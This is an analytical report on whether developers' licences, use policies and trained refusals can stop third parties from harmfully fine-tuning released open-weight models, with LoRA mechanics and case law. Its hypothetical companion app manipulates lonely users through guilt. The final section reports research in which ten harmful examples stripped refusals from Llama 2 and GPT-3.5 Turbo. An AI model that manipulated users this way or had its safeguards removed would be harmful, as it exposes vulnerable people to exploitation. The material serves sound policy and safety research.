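# Whether developer restrictions on released AI models can prevent harmful fine-tuning by third parties

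## What developers restrict and how released models are fine-tuned

Companies that build large AI models often release them for other people to use and adapt. Many attach rules, in a licence or in an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Developers also build in technical safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. A third party can still train a released model further, or fine-tune it, sometimes for a purpose the developer forbids. For example, the maker of a companion app (a product sold as a simulated friend, partner or confidant) might fine-tune a model to keep lonely users attached through guilt or flattery. Whether rules and safeguards can prevent this depends partly on what the third party receives when a developer releases a model, and partly on what the terms forbid.

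### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that it learns during training. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion of them. A model's knowledge, tone and tendency to refuse some requests all come from the same weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change any of these traits.

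Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on a smaller set of examples. For example, the maker of a companion app might collect a few thousand conversations written in the style it wants. A training program goes through them, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the word in the example, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the example's word more likely. After enough training, the model answers in that style in other conversations too.

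Fine-tuning every weight in a model takes a lot of memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory per billion parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, would need about 128 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people therefore use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *LoRA* (2021).

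Most of a model's weights sit in large grids, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original grid *W* frozen and trains two thin grids beside it, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The tuned model then runs on

*W′* = *W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

where *r*, the rank, is the width of the thin grids and *α* is a constant that scales the change. A worked count in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16. The full grid holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. The two thin grids together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or one for every 128 in the original. Training starts with *B* set to zero, so the model is at first unchanged and moves only as far as the examples push it.

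The method rests on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task needs only a change of simple structure, however large the grids are. Hu and colleagues tested this on GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, and found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. When they used rank 4 and adapted only two of the grids in each layer, the file stored for each new version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Using the small file still requires the original model. A fine-tuner can also add *BA* into *W* permanently, which produces an ordinary model that runs as fast as the original.

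LoRA lets individuals fine-tune models, at least smaller ones. Li and colleagues report that one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can tune a model of 7 billion parameters, and that a further refinement fits a 65-billion-parameter model onto a single 48-gigabyte card. The largest open-weight models need far more memory. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), just running Inkling takes at least 600 gigabytes in its compressed form and 2 terabytes in its full form, so users have to rent data-centre hardware or pay someone else to host the model.

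Researchers still disagree somewhat about how much worse LoRA performs than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized sets of examples but fell behind when the examples exceeded its capacity. The company sells fine-tuning, so it has an interest in that result. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites less favourable tests, in which researchers trained both ways under one procedure and repeated each run 10 to 20 times. LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. A gap of that size could matter for a medical classifier but probably matters little for giving a chatbot a persona and a set of conversational habits, though neither comparison tested that use.

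### Downloaded models and hosted models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up physical control of them. Third parties who download the weights have a full copy, which they can fine-tune on private data and deploy on their own infrastructure, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) points out. The developer doesn't see the training examples or users' conversations with the fine-tuned model. It can delete the download page, but existing copies remain.

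In hosted fine-tuning, the customer sends examples to a service run by the developer or another provider, which trains the model and runs the tuned version. The customer never holds the weights, and the host can inspect the examples, monitor use and close the account. The contract usually reserves these powers explicitly. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service*, which cover the company's proprietary models, allow it to remove access to any model at any time and prohibit users from obtaining the weights or training the models themselves.

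Many open-weight models are available both as downloads and through hosted services. Thinking Machines Lab offers Inkling as a download and also for fine-tuning on its own service, Tinker. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven outside platforms that run the model for customers, alongside the sites where anyone can download it. Those platforms can monitor how customers use the model and cut off access, but Meta can't necessarily do the same.

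*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) separates acceptable use policies, which govern how people use a model, from model behaviour policies, which shape what the model produces. A developer can carry out a behaviour policy by training refusals into the weights or by filtering the output. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets the trained refusals and can alter them, but the download doesn't include a filter that runs on the developer's servers. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public. How well such training survives fine-tuning is an empirical question.

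### The kinds of terms

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which come from ordinary software, let anyone use, alter, sell and redistribute the material for any purpose. The conditions are light, mainly that copies keep the licence and copyright notices. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) quotes the Apache grant as "irrevocable", so a developer cannot simply withdraw permission after releasing a model.

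Behavioural-use licences let people copy and alter a model but forbid listed uses. The best known are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). The research coalition BigScience used one for its language model BLOOM, and the BigCode coalition used another for StarCoder 2, a model that writes code.

Some companies write their own licences, which combine bans on harmful uses with commercial conditions. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* makes compliance with a separate use policy part of the contract and requires anyone who passes on a copy to include a notice naming the licence. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released must request separate permission. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids, among other things, fake reviews and failing to tell users about a system's known dangers. In the policy, Meta also asks readers to report violations,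 and it needs these reports because it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered Gemma models before the current generation, likewise made a Prohibited Use Policy part of the agreement. Anyone who published a modified Gemma model could add only terms that did not conflict with Google's.

Other company licences concern competition far more than harm. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the July 2026 licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A business that sells access to models must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. That clause would be unlikely to apply to a small companion app that ran K3 for its own customers.

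Licences change from one release to the next, so a family's reputation is a poor guide to its current terms.

| Release | Licence | What the licence restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma 4 (2026) | Apache 2.0 | No uses |
| Meta Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Model License | "Limited commercial terms"; free for many developers |
| Meta Llama 4 (April 2025) | Llama 4 Community License | Uses listed in Meta's policy; very large companies |
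| Moonshot AI Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Kimi K3 License | Large businesses that sell access to models, among other commercial conditions |
| Mistral AI Mistral 3 (December 2025) | Apache 2.0 | No uses |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | No uses |
| Z.ai GLM-4.6 | MIT | No uses |
| Tencent Hunyuan-A13B (June 2025) | Tencent Hunyuan Community License | Uses listed in Tencent's policy; large companies; no licence in the EU, the UK or South Korea |
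| Thinking Machines Lab Inkling-Small (July 2026) | Apache 2.0 | No uses in the licence; the company publishes a separate use policy |

The Mistral, Qwen, GLM and Tencent entries come from a comparison that IntuitionLabs published in September 2026. Not all of them cover the latest version of the model. GLM, for example, had reached version 5.2 by July. The last row comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

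Several of these developers have loosened their terms. Alibaba put a custom licence on its largest Qwen2.5 model, then released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Z.ai's predecessor project required commercial users to register. Google's change bears most directly on harmful fine-tuning, because the old Gemma terms prohibited a list of uses and the Apache licence announced in Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) does not. Google still restricts how people use Gemma through its own service. When Dawid_M asked on Google's developer forum whether a hobby project was allowed (*GEMMA API. Important question*), the reply was that Google's service terms and Prohibited Use Policy apply to access through its interface, unlike downloading the weights and hosting them oneself.

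### A worked example: the policy on Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to third parties who fine-tune Inkling, because it covers the model's weights "and any modified version". The policy is dated 15 July, the day Inkling was released, and anyone who downloads the weights agrees to it by doing so.

Three of its provisions are relevant to a manipulative companion app. The first forbids building the model into a product that uses "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to weaken people's capacity for informed choice. It also forbids exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's situation. The second forbids attempts to "circumvent, disable, or remove" protective measures in the model or in systems built on it. The third makes a company that lets others use Inkling through its product responsible for their compliance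 as well as its own.

The policy does not ban companion apps or mention emotional dependence. It plainly allows a simulated partner that reminds its user of yesterday's conversation. It is less clear whether it allows one that pleads with a user not to log off. The pleading may well be a manipulative technique, but a lawyer would still have to argue that it impaired an informed decision, and that choosing to end a chat counts as one. Loneliness might count as a "situation" that the app exploits, though the policy does not define the word. Other bans are easier to apply. The policy rules out systematically deceiving users into believing that they are talking to a human, content that encourages self-harm, and sexually explicit material outside scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes, so an erotic companion would probably break the policy more clearly than one that pleads with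 users to stay.

The ban on removing safeguards is also ambiguous. It could cover any removal, or only removal for a purpose the policy prohibits. The sentence goes on to mention conduct and content that the policy prohibits, and a reader can take that phrase as a limit on the whole sentence. On that narrower reading, a researcher who removes the model's refusals in order to study it is not in breach.

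The policy sets no penalty and gives the company no right to inspect anything. It provides an address for reporting incidents. It lets the company change the rules at any time and treats continued use as acceptance, but the company cannot easily observe use on other people's computers.

It is also unclear whether the policy is part of the licence. The Thinking Machines Lab model card gives Inkling's licence as Apache 2.0. On the company's page at Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, a user complained that the policy conflicts with that licence, and that the company should either attach the policy formally to the licence or stop calling the model Apache-licensed. Another user, xlr8harder, uploaded a full copy of the weights under the title *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*, with a notice that the policy is not a condition of downloading or modifying that copy. The notice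 does not rule out separate agreements between individual recipients and the company. The copy had only 25 downloads in a month, so its practical effect is slight, but it illustrates how weights can be separated from the rule that is supposed to govern them. NVIDIA (2026) lists Inkling in its own catalogue under the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement and includes the use policy only among the references. Which of these descriptions is legally correct depends on contract and copyright law.

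Besides setting a policy, Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling before release for flattery, harmful manipulation, emotional dependency and the validation of delusions, using outside testers who held long conversations with the model. The remaining weakness it reports is that the model occasionally goes along with role-play and indirectly worded requests on harmful topics. This matters for companion apps, which are largely role-play. In the model card, the company recommends that deployers add their own filters and not depend on the model's refusals, but a deployer who wants the harmful behaviour has no reason to follow this advice.

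### What thirty developers banned in 2024

Klyman's study remains the broadest survey of such policies, although it describes them as of April 2024. It covers 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main models. Klyman listed every use the policies prohibited, 127 in all, and recorded which developers named each one. Klyman treated prohibitions as the same only if their wording was nearly identical, so the total reflects differences in drafting as well as substance.

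The most common bans were on misinformation or disinformation and on harassment or abuse, each appearing in 26 of the 30 policies. Bans on privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Fewer policies named political content (nine), medical advice (eight) or weapons (seven). Emotional manipulation was not among the most frequent bans. Policies also varied greatly in how many uses they prohibited. Anthropic's named 69, while the policy of Writer, a smaller company, named 14.

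Developers disclosed much less about enforcement. In a shorter post under the same title, Klyman reported figures from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that examined ten leading developers. All ten published what they permitted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users a justification when enforcing them. The index covered fewer firms than the 30 in the larger study, and it measured only disclosure, so a company that published nothing about enforcement may still enforce its policy diligently.

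Klyman doubted that developers of open-weight models could do much to enforce their use restrictions. Courts had not tested the restrictions in RAIL licences, and few people were paid to enforce them. Klyman also argued that restrictions can dissuade people without enforcement, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and will follow a clear rule. That seems right for a firm with lawyers and a reputation to protect. It is less reassuring about manipulative companion products, where the firms of most concern have already decided that the forbidden behaviour is good for business.

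### Three meanings of "prevent"

People who argue over whether restrictions "prevent" harmful fine-tuning often mean different things by the word.

In the strict sense, preventing harmful fine-tuning means making it impossible. A developer comes closest by keeping the model's weights to itself, as OpenAI at first did in 2019 with the full version of GPT-2. A host can also make a harmful fine-tuning job impossible on its own service by rejecting it, if it recognises the job as harmful. For a model that people can download, a single person who succeeds at harmful fine-tuning with ordinary means is enough to refute the claim that restrictions prevent it.

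A restriction can also delay or discourage harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuner can still succeed, but only with more money, time, data or skill, or by accepting a worse product. These effects come in degrees, so useful evidence measures how large they are, compared with the fine-tuner's next-best option. A safeguard that added months of work to tuning one model would achieve little if the fine-tuner could download, for free, a similar model that lacked the safeguard.

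Finally, a restriction can make harmful fine-tuning punishable. Licences and use policies do not make the act harder, but they give someone grounds to respond afterwards by suing, closing an account or removing a file. They can prevent harmful fine-tuning only through deterrence, which depends on whether someone is likely to discover the breach, trace it to a person or firm they can act against, show that the terms were binding, and think the case worth the expense. A companion app that runs a privately tuned model on its own servers, and does not disclose which model it started from, can avoid discovery.

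## Whether a developer can enforce its terms in court

A hypothetical case helps test whether such terms would hold up in court. Developer A releases a model's weights under a licence that forbids removing the safeguards or using the model to manipulate people. B, a hobbyist, downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals and give it a clingy romantic persona, and uploads the result to a model-sharing site under the Apache 2.0 licence. C, a small company, downloads B's model and uses it to build a companion app that pleads with lonely users not to log off. C has never dealt with A or read its terms.

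No US court appears to have decided a case like this by December 2026. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reviewed the claims that A might bring. It found that developers had suspended accounts, but that none had asked a court for damages or an injunction over a breach of its terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) still reported no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights. Predictions about A's chances therefore rest mainly on rulings about software, databases and scraped websites.

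### Copyright in the weights

Copyright would help a developer most, because anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission. The developer could therefore sue people who never agreed to its terms as well as those who did. Open-source software licences depend on this rule. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who ignores those conditions is copying without permission. A US federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

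Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights. US copyright protects only what a human author created. In 2023 the Copyright Office applied that rule to AI-generated material, and compared a person who writes a prompt to a client who gives instructions to an artist. Henderson and Lemley see the engineers who train a model in much the same position, because they choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of weights.

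A federal appeals court has since confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025) that an author must be human, according to Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*. A might cite another case from the same article, in which the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an entirely AI-generated image, after the applicant showed control over where each piece of the composite went. A could hardly show the same control, since nobody sets a model's weights individually.

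Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for calculation. A's best reply is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of a program that somebody wrote, but no person wrote the weights.

A has some weaker arguments. It could claim copyright in its selection of training data, since US law protects an original selection of facts or works. But most developers gather text automatically and on a huge scale, which leaves little originality to protect, and the finished model rarely resembles the collection. A could also train the model to memorise some text that A wrote, then claim copyright in that text. To win, it would have to argue that models store copies of their training data, which authors suing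 AI companies claim and the companies deny. A probably does own the software it supplies for running the model, but B and C can run the weights with other software.

Even if a court found copyright in the weights, A would have to show that B or C had broken a condition of the licence and not just a promise in it. Only a limit closely tied to the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying and adapting, supports a copyright claim. The owner can enforce other terms only as a contract. A rule that every copy must carry A's licence is clearly connected to copying, so B could be liable for replacing it. A ban on manipulating lonely people has much less to do with copying. A court might well treat it as a promise, which A could not enforce against C because C made no promises to A.

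### The contract with B

Without copyright, A must rely mainly on contract law, where it has a fairly good case against B. US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which users must click to accept before getting access. They are much less willing to enforce "browsewrap" terms, which are posted on a website and meant to bind everyone who uses it. Some sign-in pages fall between the two, with a notice near the button that continuing means accepting the terms. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta and Stability AI, which makes image generators, ask people to click before downloading weights from their official pages. If A did the same, B probably entered into a contract.

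Whether a third party read the developer's terms hardly matters in court. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined 86 generative AI tools and found terms attached to every one. It notes that US courts treat such terms as contracts, although an earlier study found that only 0.2% of internet users in a large sample opened the linked terms.

B has a better defence if it got the weights from someone other than A. Many people re-upload models, and someone who downloads one of these copies may never see A's terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (January 2024), a federal court in California refused to apply Meta's terms to a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram data without logging in. B could make a similar argument about an unofficial copy of the weights.

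The licence can also undermine the use policy. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Apache 2.0 leaves no room for further limits on use, because it grants broad rights and fully lists the conditions for redistribution. Inkling's users complained of the same conflict. To enforce such a policy, a developer would have to persuade a court that it is a separate contract and that B accepted it, even though the licence already gave B everything B needed.

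Courts will at least consider claims that breaking an open-source licence is a breach of contract. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* describes a lawsuit by open-source programmers against companies behind AI code generators. The judge dismissed their claims under a copyright statute and their requests for unjust enrichment and punitive damages, but let the claims for breach of the open-source licences continue. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had broken the licences. The programmers also had an advantage over A because they had written their code themselves.

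### Why the contract does not bind C

A contract binds only the parties to it, a rule lawyers call privity. Suppose developer A releases a model under restrictive terms, B reposts it under Apache 2.0, and C downloads it from B's page, where Apache 2.0 is the only visible licence. A may have a claim against B for changing the licence, but that doesn't mean C has agreed to the original one.

Courts have sometimes allowed restrictions to follow a product from one owner to the next. Henderson and Lemley say that these cases generally involve terms that are attached to a particular object or piece of software and shown to each new user. B removed A's terms, so C was not shown them when downloading the model. Courts are also reluctant to let a company restrict what strangers do with something the company doesn't own.

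A could instead accuse C of interfering with A's contract with B. In general, A would have to show that C knew about the contract and did something to bring about the breach. Finding a file on a public website isn't enough. If C had paid B to download the model, strip out the refusals and replace the licence, A would have a much stronger case against both of them. To prove it, A would need their messages or payment records.

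A cautious company can therefore easily avoid A's terms by waiting for someone else to publish a suitable derivative model and downloading that, without clicking to accept A's licence. B remains liable in theory, but if B is a hobbyist, they may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money.

### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

B could also argue that federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, A's contract. Preemption stops people from using state law, including contract law, to create substitutes for copyright. It can apply even to material that has no copyright, because Congress deliberately left some things free to copy and companies could otherwise take away that freedom through their terms.

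Express preemption under section 301 of the Copyright Act defeats a claim if the material is of a general type that copyright covers and the claim protects a right equivalent to one that copyright grants, such as the right to copy or adapt. The claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a promise is enough of an extra element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, let a company enforce a ban on commercial use of its telephone database, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who make it, while copyright restricts everybody. Many courts have followed that decision. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), however, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected a claim by Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics,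 that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court decided that it was trying to use a contract to control copying.

Henderson and Lemley group the Sixth Circuit with the Second and consider the law in the Ninth, which includes California, uncertain. Many AI companies are based in California, and Newman and Sawicki found that a large majority of the terms they studied require disputes to be resolved in the provider's home jurisdiction. A California developer's own terms could therefore require it to litigate where the law is unsettled.

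A developer could try to avoid express preemption by arguing that weights are purely functional and therefore outside copyright's subject matter. The Eleventh Circuit accepted a similar argument about ideas in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004). Henderson and Lemley think the decision was wrong and hope other courts ignore it. The argument would also be awkward for a developer that had just claimed copyright in the same weights.

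The other form, conflict preemption, applies when enforcing state law would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) explains how Judge William Alsup used it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold the data. X sued under its terms of use, although its users owned the posts.

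Henderson and Lemley give three reasons why Alsup ruled against X. X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, yet it wanted to stop others from copying them. Its terms would have removed the right of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. They would also have restricted material, such as usernames and like counts, that Congress had left free. Alsup was especially troubled that X imposed the same terms on hundreds of millions of people, none of whom had negotiated them. A's licence is also a standard form, and it covers something that A probably doesn't own, so the comparison counts against A.

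### Why bans on harmful use do better

Henderson and Lemley think that bans on using a model's output to train a competitor are the terms most vulnerable to preemption. These bans control copying and adaptation, as Genius tried to do, and also restrict competition. A developer that trained its own model on other people's work also looks hypocritical when it imposes such a ban.

A ban on harmful use has a better chance, because it targets what someone does to other people. Henderson and Lemley compare it with *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), in which surfers sued a clothing company for using a photograph of them in an advertising campaign. Copyright in the photograph did not defeat their claim, because the company had gone beyond republishing the picture and used the surfers' identities to sell clothes. A could similarly argue that it objects to C using the model to exploit lonely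 people, rather than to the copying itself. Alsup also accepted that copyright law should not override state privacy laws, and Henderson and Lemley argue that courts should treat genuine bans on harmful use the same way. They are less confident that courts will do so if Alsup's approach spreads.

Henderson and Lemley think courts are most likely to enforce specific terms that are far removed from copying. A term such as "Do not use the model to discourage a user from ending a conversation" would be easier to defend than a general ban on manipulation, because it is unclear what a general ban covers.

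In the example, however, B's clearest breaches are the ones A may struggle to enforce, even though B clearly agreed to the licence. B altered the model to remove its refusals and distributed it under different terms. Copyright controls adaptation and distribution, so preemption threatens these claims most. C broke the ban on manipulation, which is more likely to survive preemption, but C never agreed to the licence. A would be in a better position if C had clicked to accept the licence, fine-tuned the weights itself and launched the app, because A would then have a contract claim over a term that has a fair chance of surviving.

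### The Reddit ruling of 2026

A more recent decision is somewhat encouraging for A. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had taken posts from Reddit's site to train the Claude models. Reddit based the suit on its user agreement and other state-law claims, not on copyright. On 30 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson, who sits in the same federal district as Alsup did, ruled that copyright law did not preempt any of the claims and sent the case back to state court, according to a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

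According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), the judge accepted that copyright covers the posts but found that Reddit's agreement supplied an extra element by imposing duties beyond copyright. The agreement restricted how people could access the site and prohibited conduct that might impair the site's technical systems.

The ruling decided which court should hear the case, leaving room for a later dispute over preemption as a defence. In its motion to return the case to state court, Reddit (2026) distinguished complete preemption, which decides whether a case belongs in federal court, from ordinary preemption, which a defendant raises against the claim itself. The facts also differ from A's case. Anthropic allegedly got past barriers on Reddit's live service, whereas C runs a downloaded file on its own computers and puts no load on A's servers. A can still use the broader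 point that terms of use may create duties that copyright doesn't, and its ban on manipulation is at least as far from copying as Reddit's rules on access.

### Laws on hacking and circumvention

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. A might argue that trained refusals are such a lock and that B bypassed it. But the refusals may not protect any copyrighted work, and A gave B the entire model, so B already had access. Refusals are also unreliable, since users can get past some of them by rephrasing a question or fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose. The Copyright Office said in 2024 that bypassing a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention under the relevant section.

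According to Sookman, a federal judge in New York ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that a company does not violate the ban on circumventing technical protections by ignoring robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages of a website to avoid. A licence that asks people not to remove safeguards is a similar sort of instruction, since it does not technically prevent them from doing so.

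Another part of the DMCA prohibits removing copyright information, but only when the removal helps or hides copyright infringement, so A would again need a copyright in the weights to use it against B for replacing the licence.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without permission or who "exceed authorized access". Companies used to argue that anyone who broke a website's terms had exceeded their access. The Supreme Court ended most such claims in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) by holding that a person who is allowed to look at certain information does not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. Some scholars still argue that removing a safeguard could count as breaking into a closed part of a model. Henderson and Lemley find this argument unconvincing when the developer has already given the user all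 the weights.

The developer's remaining claims are no more promising. A claim for computer trespass generally requires damage to the developer's computers, and the third party uses its own. Copyright law often preempts claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition when the real complaint is about copying. The developer also cannot easily claim the weights as a trade secret after publishing them.

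These laws apply more strongly to hosted models. Someone who breaks through a login to reach a model on the developer's servers is much more like a conventional hacker, and Henderson and Lemley consider such claims better tested.

### What A could win, and why it might not sue

If A establishes that B breached the contract, it still has to prove a loss. Contract damages normally compensate a party for what it lost through the breach, and A gave the weights away, so it lost no sale when B uploaded an altered copy. The people harmed by C's app may have suffered a great deal, but their losses aren't A's. In *Bright Data*, the court held that X Corp. could not show an injury from the copying of public posts that it didn't own.

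A's most plausible loss is to its reputation. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing a group that had used ChatGPT for a disinformation campaign after newspapers blamed the company. A would find it harder to prove such a loss from a companion app. If C doesn't say which model it uses, C is hard to find and few people will connect the app with A.

An injunction, or court order, requiring B to take the model down might be more useful than money, but C could keep using its copy. Under copyright, A would have had much better remedies, including, in some cases, fixed statutory damages without proof of loss.

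Some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world, so the cost of suing probably isn't the main obstacle. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers hold back partly because they need data themselves. Developers train models on text from websites, many of which have terms that forbid it. A developer that persuades a court to enforce terms of use against a third party also helps the websites that might sue the developer.

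If Anthropic sued someone for breaking its usage policy, which forbids many uses of Claude, the defendant could cite Anthropic's own filings in its case against Reddit. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) reported that when Reddit invoked a user agreement, Anthropic argued that copyright law preempted the claims. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* reported that Anthropic later dismissed Reddit's contract and other state-law headings as "mere labels".

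Companies that own social networks have the opposite worry, that a suit over misuse of a model would risk a ruling that weakened their other terms. Meta, which releases Llama, wants courts to enforce its terms against people who scrape Facebook and Instagram. Henderson and Lemley also expect companies to enforce bans on competition before bans on harmful use, because competition costs them money. Developers are therefore unlikely to sue a small companion app first.

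### Europe and China

Henderson and Lemley cite scholars of EU and Canadian law who have similar doubts about copyright in weights. The EU also has a separate right, which the US lacks, that protects substantial investment in a database. That right fits weights poorly because EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing by itself.

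A's contract with B may be easier to enforce under EU law. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Database Directive does not stop the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract, subject to national law. This is nearly the opposite of Alsup's reasoning, but A would still have no contract with C.

Two European rulings address whether a model's weights contain other people's work, but neither gives the developer ownership of the weights. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics because the models could reproduce them. In London, the High Court held that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes the disagreement, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) listed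 the London case as under appeal in February. The Munich approach might give songwriters a stronger claim to stop B's upload than A has.

The clearest judicial support for protecting weights comes from China. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, accused a rival app of copying a model it had trained to turn photographs and videos into cartoon-style images. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, according to China IP Law Update's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law*. The court found the two models nearly identical and held that unfair-competition law protected the architecture and parameters, because Douyin had invested heavily in them and gained a commercial advantage. It did not protect them through copyright.

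Such a rule could apply to a company like C because it doesn't depend on a contract. But Douyin complained that a direct competitor had taken its model without permission. Here, A invited the public to download its weights, and C sells companionship, not models. A would have to persuade the court that breaking a use policy is unfair competition even when the two companies don't compete directly.

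### The case for keeping the terms

Defenders of behavioural-use licences also make arguments that don't depend on lawsuits. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) presents the clauses as optional and finds an emerging consensus among developers about which uses to forbid. It acknowledges that restrictive licences could slow research or cause confusion, and that developers lack good ways to check whether people comply.

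Some evidence supports Klyman's view that terms can dissuade people without enforcement. Henderson and Lemley cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should honour contracts even when the law wouldn't require it. They also note that companies may follow doubtful terms to avoid a long lawsuit that they would probably win. Similarly, Newman and Sawicki say that one-sided consumer terms can keep discouraging people after lawmakers have declared them void.

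This kind of deterrence works only on people who know about the terms. C has never seen A's policy and has little reason to look for it. Terms may even deter safety researchers more than they deter C. Henderson and Lemley point to the Llama 3.2 policy, which forbids circumventing or removing safety measures and has no exception for good-faith research. A careful university lawyer may take that ban seriously.

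Terms can also prohibit conduct that US lawmakers cannot easily ban. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, while a private company has more freedom to refuse to support it. A law against an app's affectionate or guilt-inducing messages, for example, might raise a First Amendment problem. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge this advantage but still prefer legislation to private rules, because elected governments answer to the public. They warn policymakers not to rely on licences until a court has tested them. California has already passed a law that requires some developers to include particular terms in their licences.

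A can revoke B's licence, but this may achieve little once B has downloaded the weights. If A has no copyright in the weights, B may not need a licence to keep using them, and C's copy will still run. If A had hosted the fine-tuning instead, it could have ended B's access by closing B's account.

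## Laboratory tests of removing and hardening built-in safeguards

A safeguard built into a model's weights is copied along with them, so it could apply even to a company that downloads the weights from a third party and never sees the developer's terms. But anyone who has the weights can alter them. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much alteration it takes to remove a safeguard and tested whether developers can make removal harder.

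### How little it takes to remove refusals

In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that are now old: Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's hosted service. They tested the fine-tuned models with 330 harmful requests based on uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that received a 5.

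GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 1.8% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning and 88.8% after training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general. OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not stop the fine-tuning. The researchers told the company before they published, and it may have tightened the checks since.

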